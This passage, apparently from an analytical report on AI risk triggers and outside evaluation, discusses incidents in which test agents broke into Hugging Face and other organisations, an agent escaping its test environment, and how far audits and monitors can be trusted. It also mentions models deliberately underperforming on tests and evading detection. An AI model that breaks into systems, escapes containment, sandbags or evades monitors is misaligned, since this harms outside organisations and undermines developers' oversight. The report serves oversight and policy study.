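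Sceptics doubt that such events reveal much about the products people use. Breakthrough Journal argues that every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misbehaviour in released models with reasonable safeguards. OpenAI's follow-up tests partly support this. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

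An incident rate from testing therefore can't be applied directly to released models. But the organisations the agents broke into were real, and developers will keep testing new models with reduced safeguards. A thief who stole a model's weights could also run the model without safeguards. These incidents are good evidence of how well companies contain their models during development, but weaker evidence of the danger to the public from ordinary use.

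### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in its review.

Neither company's account cites a written threshold that required these steps. The thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework are levels of capability, so no number of break-ins would cross one. OpenAI gave the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model as another reason for strengthening its safeguards, so the breach may not fully explain the pause. Management decided that the events were serious enough to act on, and different managers could have decided otherwise.

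After the breach, OpenAI adopted a rule that works like an incident trigger. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also began requiring staff to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation where those models use tools.

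The 30-minute rule may have applied to an incident on 20 September. California alleges that an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If the alert was in the most severe class and staff received it promptly, they exceeded the limit by about an hour and a half. If it was in a lower class, the rule did not apply, and the weakness was in how the alert was classified.

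Governments also responded without fixed thresholds. Australia set up a taskforce and a review, and Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. In the United States, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, and California is asking a court to order the company to change its practices.

### What a record of no catastrophes can show

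None of these events was a catastrophe, and it is tempting to treat several years without one as evidence that the risk is low. The evidence is weak. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

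e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

After three years without an event, the true rate could still be as high as one a year. At that rate, three years would bring three events on average, but there is about a 5 percent chance of none. Ruling out a rate above one a century with the same confidence would take 300 years without an event.

| Assumption about the three years | Highest compatible rate |
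|---|---|
| Constant rate, and people detect every event | 1 a year |
| Constant rate, and people detect half of the events | 2 a year |
| The rate doubles every year, and people detect every event | 1.7 in the third year, 3.4 in the fourth |

The last row matters most for AI, because models become more capable every year and a clean record comes partly from weaker, earlier models. Combining records from several developers doesn't solve the problem. Ten developers with three clean years each have 30 developer-years, which lowers the limit to 0.1 a year per developer, but the limit for all ten together is still one a year.

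A single catastrophe would justify action because of its damage and because it proved that such a disaster was possible, but the rate of catastrophes would still be very uncertain. After one event in three years, the 95 percent interval runs from about one every 120 years to nearly two a year.

Murray and colleagues think data on harm from AI are too scarce to check most risk models. They make an exception for biological weapons, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. By the formula above, that limit is loose unless the period without attacks is long, and a long period consists mostly of years before capable AI existed.

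Smaller harms leave more data. Murray and colleagues cite research that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI to identify typical attacks and the steps that take the most resources from attackers. A regulator could use records like these to follow trends in fraud or phishing, but could learn little from them about an attack much larger than any of the 12,000.

### Near misses

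Near misses happen earlier and more often than disasters. An OpenAI agent gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 46 days before the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A rule to stop the affected runs whenever an agent reached the internet without permission could have prevented the breach, if the team that saw the signs had reported them to someone with the power to stop the runs.

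Near misses are less useful for estimating how often catastrophes will happen. Suppose a company records 200 near misses in a year, and none becomes a catastrophe. By the same reasoning as before, up to 1.5 percent of near misses could turn into catastrophes, or three a year. One year without a catastrophe gives the same limit on its own, so counting the near misses doesn't improve the estimate.

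Near misses become informative when a company can learn from other evidence how often the remaining safeguards would fail. If staged tests show that one escape in 200 gets past both the monitor and the network controls, 200 near misses a year imply about one serious escape a year. The tests have to cover both safeguards together, because the two may fail in the same cases.

Staff also have to be willing to report near misses. In US aviation, NASA collects voluntary reports and removes names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. A similar scheme for AI could reassure individual employees, but it would do less to reassure a company that expects a report to delay its next model.

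### The incentive not to look

Anthropic found its three incidents because it reviewed a very large number of runs. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six relevant runs, and a sample of 10,000 would have had a 36 percent chance. A company that checks a small sample can therefore truthfully report that it found nothing even if incidents occurred.

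Reporting laws can make this worse if the deadline runs from discovery, because a company that doesn't look for incidents won't discover any to report. OpenAI's review found the Medicare breach, which California then cited in its lawsuit. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Whatever the merits of the case, other companies can see that publishing incidents can harm a company.

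A trigger based on the number of reported incidents would add to those drawbacks and could punish the wrong developer. Suppose one developer has 100 escapes and detects 90 percent of them, while another has 300 and detects 10 percent. If both report every escape they detect, a limit of 50 reported escapes would stop the more careful developer, which reports 90, but not the other, which reports 30.

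Regulators could correct for this by measuring how much each company misses. If testers stage escapes at both companies, and one detects 90 percent of them and the other 10 percent, dividing the reported counts by those rates gives the true figures of 100 and 300. The correction works only if the staged escapes are about as hard to detect as real ones.

A law could also require companies to search for incidents, for example by making developers screen every run in which a model can use tools and report how many they screened. The penalty for not searching would have to exceed what a company expects to lose by finding something, or it would still do better by not looking. Someone outside the company would also need access to its logs to confirm the search, and so far outsiders have had only limited access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*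 (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in May and June.

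## Who outside the developer can check each variable

An outside check, such as METR and Redwood Research's review of one week of OpenAI's logs, can be thorough in one respect and weak in another. It therefore helps to ask four separate questions about each trigger variable:

- Can an outsider see the raw evidence, such as logs, transcripts and chip records, or only the developer's summary?
- Can an outsider repeat the measurement?
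- Can an outsider confirm that the tested model is the one in use?
- Can an outsider publish a disagreement with the developer?

| Variable | See raw evidence | Repeat the measurement | Confirm the model | Publish a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rarely, since companies keep it confidential | Yes, by recounting from the records | Only by linking the training run to the released weights | Yes, but outside estimates are rough |
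| Benchmark scores | Only with the transcripts | Yes, with the model, the tasks and the same conditions | Not from the model's name | Yes, if the tester's contract allows it |
| Pace of progress | Only from inside the company | Yes, with scores for unreleased models | Only with internal dates and versions | Yes, though the company may redact the evidence |
| Uplift trials | Partly, since some data would help attackers | Rarely, because of cost and time | Often not, since testers remove filters | Depends on who ran or reviewed the trial |
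| Expert judgment | Only with the full internal record | Yes, by giving a second panel the same record | Only if the record identifies the version | Depends on the reviewer's terms |
| Incident data | Sometimes, from victims' logs | Outsiders can reanalyse the logs but not rerun the event | Often uncertain | Yes, for victims and governments |

A variable that is easy for a developer to measure can be almost impossible for anyone else to confirm. Training compute is the clearest example, because the public has almost no access to the developer's records. Other variables are easy for outsiders to check but have little to do with danger, such as a model's score on an old public quiz that every new model passes.

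### Compute records and outside estimates

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company considers some information, such as compute and training details, too commercially sensitive to publish. Outsiders can still estimate compute from hardware. Suppose press reports suggest that a developer trained a model on 20,000 H100 chips. If training took two to six months at 20 to 60 percent utilisation, the total would be between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range. The model would exceed the EU limit, but it would be unclear whether it exceeded the American ones.

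A cloud company's bill would narrow the range. If it showed that the developer rented all 20,000 chips for 100 days, the total would lie between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The bill couldn't settle whether the total passed 10²⁶, because it wouldn't show how efficiently the chips worked. It also wouldn't show whether they trained one model, trained several or answered customers' questions. An inspector would need the developer's training logs to find that out. If the developer owns its data centres, there are no outside supplier's records to check against its own.

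An inspector could calculate the number of training operations from a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. But even the METR staff who now work inside Anthropic have no access to model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, they cannot use this method.

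The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in a separate review of Anthropic, METR examined internal data on training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration. Readers cannot repeat that check without the data.

### Access to models and secret tasks

Companies often use proprietary internal tests to check whether their models have crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for outsiders to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it, which outsiders could audit now and a regulator could enforce later.

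To repeat a benchmark, a tester needs the model, the tasks and the same test conditions. If the model's filters block dangerous requests, the tester also needs a version without them. Outsiders can buy access to most released models, but only the developer can supply an unfiltered or unreleased one.

Publishing a test's tasks lets anyone repeat it, but future models may then learn the answers in training. If one institute keeps the tasks secret, everyone else has to trust that institute. The institute could reduce this reliance by giving a second tester a confidential copy and publishing the tasks once it stops using them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read even secret tasks as they arrive.

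A government tester such as AISI can publish results that differ from the company's, as it did for GPT-5.5. Outsiders would need the transcripts and the exact version of the model to resolve the difference.

It is hard to confirm a model's version from its test scores. One version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's network in three of ten attempts, and the other in six of ten. If the two had been equally capable, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 37 percent of the time, given nine successes in all. Comparing two models' scores therefore doesn't prove whether they are the same model.

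A cryptographic hash would be more reliable. It is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. A tester could compute the hash of the tested model's weights, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. The hash would not cover the filters or tools around the model, so the inspector would have to record those separately.

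*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a caveat from an early evaluation of GPT-4 that a reliable judgment would require evaluators to experiment on the final deployed version and fine-tune the model themselves. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model cannot see.

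### METR's check on the pace of progress

The most detailed outside check of any trigger variable so far is METR's review of the pace of progress at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

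METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

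Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate, could explain the results from the public models alone. He thinks that explanation no longer fits when internal models are included, so the conclusion depends on access to unreleased models.

Even this much access didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. One condition is that progress must be twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of that increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than the required doubling. If the true rate were 2.8 and AI's share were the same, AI would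 have made progress about 2.1 times as fast, just enough to meet the condition. METR regards both the rate and AI's share as very uncertain.

The public cannot examine much of the evidence behind these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that the redactions affected them, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

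METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

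Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's private report put the figure just below 2 and added that a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A reader of the public report alone would not have known how close the company was to 2.

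### Trial data and written reasons

An outsider can check the design of an uplift trial from its protocol, especially if the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues did. Repeating the whole trial is much slower and more expensive. At lower cost, a second team can regrade the samples or read participants' conversations with the models, as SecureBio and RAND did.

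Trial data can also help attackers, so reviewers may have to work in confidence. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. According to CNA, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, but METR does not. Security is a good reason to screen a biology report, but a right to remove only dangerous details would protect the public without letting Anthropic block an unwelcome conclusion.

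A reviewer needs a company's written reasons and any internal dissent to check its judgment. For a 2025 review, METR read an unredacted draft in which an internal Anthropic team criticised the company's risk report. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions behind the company's argument, but could not publish the answers.

METR used similar access to review the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had seen five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was small and had vague questions. METR could therefore dispute both Anthropic's evidence and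 its reasoning from that evidence.

Employees can report disagreements that were never written down, but only if they feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could make later interviews less useful even if the dismissals were justified.

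### Incident logs

Incidents can leave records outside the developer's control, as they did at Hugging Face and Epoch AI. Victims can learn from their logs what the agents did, but usually not which model the agents ran on or what instructions they had.

Outside investigators need the developer's logs, and time to read them, to check the model's reasoning and the test conditions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit were first given two days at OpenAI to investigate the breach, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident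 or missing key details.

Investigators could measure how much such errors matter by rereading a random sample of the logs themselves. Suppose the AI agents flag 200 of 10,000 transcripts as suspicious, and people find a problem in 3 of 300 unflagged ones. That would suggest about 100 missed transcripts, half as many as the agents flagged. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 280, but the investigators would know that the first count was incomplete.

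Developers may also resist legal demands for logs. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his complaint alleges that OpenAI replied with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. It also alleges that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about its losses of control. OpenAI says its investigation was extensive and transparent, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

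### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The companies have since made very different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

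OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what internal risk teams can see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
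| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | No results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitors | The announcement gives no detailed terms |
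| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk only to staff OpenAI approves. OpenAI responds that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but reaches a similar conclusion about the promise.

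Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction matters most for triggers. The Hugging Face agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. If Transluce studied a similar model, it might be unable to tell the public what it found. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on a warning, but the public would not know whether the committee had received one.

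The evaluators are at least allowed to explain what they could not check. Apollo can publish the limits of its work and disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something employees said. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. A regulator could treat such a refusal as a reason to request the evidence directly.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a clearer task for these teams, which is to try to verify or disprove specific safety claims stated by the developer and publish each result. For example, a developer could claim that its monitors cover every run in which a model uses tools. An evaluator with the complete list of runs could look for exceptions, and finding one would disprove the claim.

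### Powers to demand evidence

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission unless a law requires access. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to get access. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

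The Commission could use these powers to answer the questions about raw evidence, repetition and the identity of a model. Any disagreement is less certain to become public, because the Commission must protect trade secrets. A developer could also contest the use of these powers on a model it keeps for internal research.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Critics argue that this penalises a company for breaking its own promises without requiring it to meet a common standard. Suppose one developer promises that its monitors will catch 99 percent of staged attacks and they catch 95, while another promises 80 and its monitors catch 85. Only the first developer has broken its promise, even though its monitors are better. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise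 little, or to word their promises so that nobody can test them.

SB 53 has other enforceable duties, including incident reporting and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These help when a company hides or misstates something, but they don't make a weak threshold stricter. According to The Vanguard USA, California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law.

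Illinois will require audits from 2028. To check more than paperwork, auditors will need the test transcripts and logs, and the right to rerun a sample of tests. If they can only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, their audits will have the same weakness as SB 53. A registry of auditors, as in California, can help companies and officials find qualified people, but it doesn't give those auditors any access.

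The White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September also calls for independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders investigate and publish. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners have a regulator's legal authority behind them.

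### The costs of outside checks

Anthropic has a serious argument for secrecy. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. Faster competitors would increase the danger METR is studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a given redaction. A second evaluator or a government office could read the full version and report whether the redactions change the conclusions.

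Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator that held unreleased weights would be a much more valuable target, which is a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and hardware, but the developer can then observe what they examine.

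An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these evaluations, although they accept free computing. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is also evaluating its models, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, and may hesitate to publish something that could end that access. If all developers paid into a shared fund and a regulator chose the evaluators, evaluators would depend less on the companies for money and access.

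The work need not be very expensive. METR's review of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Similar reviews at five companies twice a year would take roughly 275 person-weeks a year, or about six full-time staff. METR secured funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, so access looks scarcer than money for this kind of check. Smaller evaluators may have more trouble raising funds.

Delay is harder to avoid. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if a company had 60 days to respond and released a new model about every two months, the public would learn of a problem found on release day just before the next model arrived. A regulator could avoid this by requiring assessors to report a crossed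 threshold to it immediately and publish the details later.

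## Triggers that combine several variables

No single variable is easy to measure, available early, closely related to harm and easy for outsiders to confirm, so many real triggers use more than one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists how to use different thresholds together as an open question.

A trigger can fire when either of two variables crosses its threshold, or only when both do. A regulator can use an easily measured variable to decide which models get a closer test, or combine several variables into a weighted index. The rules can also let a person or committee override a measured result.

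### Either test or both

Suppose a regulator has two tests whose errors are independent. Each detects 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones. If a positive result on either test activates the trigger, the rule misses a dangerous model only when both tests do, which happens 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the time. The rule therefore detects 96 percent of dangerous models, but it also flags 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent, of harmless ones. If the trigger requires positive results on both tests, detection falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and false alarms fall to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

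The table applies these rates to 2,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 100 | Harmless models flagged, out of 1,900 | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80 | 380 | 17 percent |
| Either test | 96 | 684 | 12 percent |
| Both tests | 64 | 76 | 46 percent |

The "either" and "both" rules differ only when the tests disagree. Because the tests are equally reliable, one positive and one negative result leave the model with the same 5 percent chance of being dangerous as before testing. The regulator therefore has to decide whether a 5 percent chance justifies the duty. In the earlier example of a $10 billion danger, that chance would justify a notice to officials but not a halt.

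With more tests, a rule that fires on any one of them flags more harmless models, and a rule that requires all of them misses more dangerous ones. With five such tests, the first rule flags 67 percent of harmless models, and the second catches only 33 percent of dangerous ones. A rule that requires any three of the five catches 94 percent of dangerous models and flags only 6 percent of harmless ones.

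OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 contains both rules that require any one of several conditions and rules that require all of them. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The middle tier for loss of control describes a model that roughly matches human experts at long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade detection. If OpenAI requires both, a model that reliably evades detection but falls well short of human experts at those tasks stays below that tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

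Time can also be a variable. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI updates its published risk assessment when something material changes, such as further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months, which could catch a change nobody had noticed. But OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases a more capable model every two months would qualify for this exception about half the time, even if customers kept using the older model.

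### Shared errors

These gains shrink if the tests tend to be wrong about the same models. The table shows how the two-test rules perform as the tests' errors become more correlated.

| Correlation between errors | Either test: detection and false alarms | Both tests: detection and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 and 36 percent | 64 and 4 percent |
| 0.5 | 88 and 28 percent | 72 and 12 percent |
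| 1 | 80 and 20 percent | 80 and 20 percent |

At a correlation of 1, the second test always gives the same result as the first, so running it adds no information. If all five tests always agreed, the three-of-five rule would also return to a single test's rates of 80 and 20 percent.

Two capability tests can easily be wrong for the same reason. Testers might use the same weak tools for both, or a model might recognise both as tests and deliberately do badly. The weak tools that hid GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability in one early test would probably have hidden it in a second. Developers could measure how much the tests' errors overlap by hiding a known ability in a model and checking which tests find it.

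Variables of different kinds are less likely to fail in the same cases. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. A small, efficient model could stay below the compute limit and still attract millions of users. Regulators can't count those users before release, so pairing compute with user numbers would catch such a model only after the public had it.

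### A cheap filter before a closer test

Suppose a filter passes 95 percent of dangerous models to a test that catches 80 percent of those it receives. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, of dangerous models. This is a "both must fire" rule, and running the cheaper measurement first saves money. If the filter also passes 30 percent of harmless models, the regulator tests 665 of the 2,000 models. At $1 million a test, that costs $665 million instead of $2 billion.

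The filter misses 5 of the 100 dangerous models, and the test misses 19 of the remaining 95. Testers might later find some of the 19 by repeating the test with better tools, but nobody examines the 5 that the filter missed, so even a perfect test would catch only 95.

The filter can also get worse without anyone noticing. Erben and colleagues say the link between compute in the main training run and capability has already weakened. If the filter's detection rate fell from 95 to 60 percent, the two stages together would catch only 48 percent of dangerous models. The test would still catch 80 percent of the dangerous models it received, so its results would not reveal the drop.

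A regulator looking for dangerous models that the filter missed would do better to test those flagged by evidence such as an unexpectedly high benchmark score or a user's report than to test a random sample. With 5 dangerous models among 1,335 exclusions, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 32 percent chance of including any of them.

### Weighted indexes

An index can use information that a yes-or-no rule discards, such as how far a model is above or below each threshold. But averaging the scores can hide a serious danger. Suppose one model scores 95 on a cyber test and 10 on a biology test, while another scores 60 on both. Their averages are 52.5 and 60, so a trigger set at 60 fires only for the second model, even though the first may be far more dangerous. Using the higher of the two scores would avoid this problem, but that is the same as an "either" rule, which fires when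 at least one score reaches 60.

The weights should depend on how informative each test is. If the tests' errors are independent, a positive result should count in proportion to the logarithm of the test's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. A test that detects 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of safe ones has a ratio of 4. A test that detects 60 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent has a ratio of 12, so its positive results should get about 1.8 times as much weight, although it misses more dangerous models. Negative results need separate weights. Regulators don't have reliable error rates for dangerous AI models, so they would have to choose the weights by judgment.

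Effective compute is a simpler index. It multiplies the operations used in training by an estimate of how much more efficient the training methods are than a reference method. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and methods four times as efficient has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler consider this a better guide to risk than the raw count but much harder to measure. If plausible estimates of the efficiency gain run from 1.5 to 8 times, the model's effective compute could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵, a range that spans the EU's limit. Counting the operations more precisely wouldn't narrow that range much.

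### Overrides that tighten or relax

The effect of an override on a trigger depends on its direction. Suppose a test has the same 80 and 20 percent rates as before, and a committee makes an independent judgment. If the committee can only add safeguards after a reassuring test, the combination is an "either" rule. If it can only waive safeguards after a worrying test, the combination is a "both" rule. If it can do either, its judgment decides every case and the test is only advisory.

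The table compares a careful committee, which is as accurate as the test, with a reluctant one that would act on 50 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones.

| Committee's power | Careful committee: detection and false alarms | Reluctant committee: detection and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 and 20 percent | 80 and 20 percent |
| Can only tighten | 96 and 36 percent | 90 and 24 percent |
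| Can only relax | 64 and 4 percent | 40 and 1 percent |
| Can do either | 80 and 20 percent | 50 and 5 percent |

A committee that can only tighten the trigger can't lower detection below 80 percent, even if it is reluctant to act. If it can also loosen the trigger, it can justify inaction whatever the score, by citing a low one as reassurance and dismissing a high one as a flaw in the test.

Real committees see the test results before they decide, so a good committee could do better than these figures suggest. It might discover, for example, that a faulty grader had inflated a score. If the committee could only tighten restrictions, that false alarm would stand, and repeated false alarms could lead a company to abandon the trigger or raise its threshold. A rule could let the committee relax restrictions but make that harder than tightening them, for instance by requiring new evidence and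 the agreement of someone who wouldn't profit from the release.

### The EU's presumption and designation

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high impact capabilities.

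Erben and colleagues explain that capabilities count as high-impact when they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is therefore a proxy for a model's rank among its competitors, which is only indirectly related to danger. If the leading models improve quickly, an older model could fall well behind them and still be able to help an amateur make a weapon.

The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. They also cover the model's number of registered end users and its reach, which is legally presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex sets no weights and no minimum number of criteria that a model must meet, so officials have to judge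 the evidence as a whole.

| Step | Who starts it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notification after crossing the compute limit | Provider | Applies the duties by presumption |
| Rebuttal of the presumption | Provider | Removes the duties if the Commission accepts the arguments |
| Designation | Commission, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel | Adds a model that the compute limit missed |
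| Reassessment of a designation | Provider, after at least six months | Removes the duties if the Commission agrees |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says the provider has the burden of rebutting the presumption. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is unclear. If the provider's tests leave a 50 percent chance that the model is among the most capable, the duties stay in place, but they would lapse if the Commission had to prove its case.

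Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a provider contesting the presumption must show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. On that reading, good safeguards alone would not be enough. Freshfields also notes that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A provider contesting the presumption at that stage would have to rely on predictions, because it would have no finished model to test.

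Removing a designation takes longer than making one. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A model could lose its commercial importance during the six-month wait. A company that released a leading model every 61 days would have released about three more by then.

In practice, compute has the most influence because it is the only route that applies the duties without a decision by officials. To designate a smaller model, the Commission has to learn about it, collect evidence and defend its conclusion. The Commission can use this power to catch models that the compute filter misses, but how many it catches depends on how actively it and its panel look for them.

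### Revenue and cost tests

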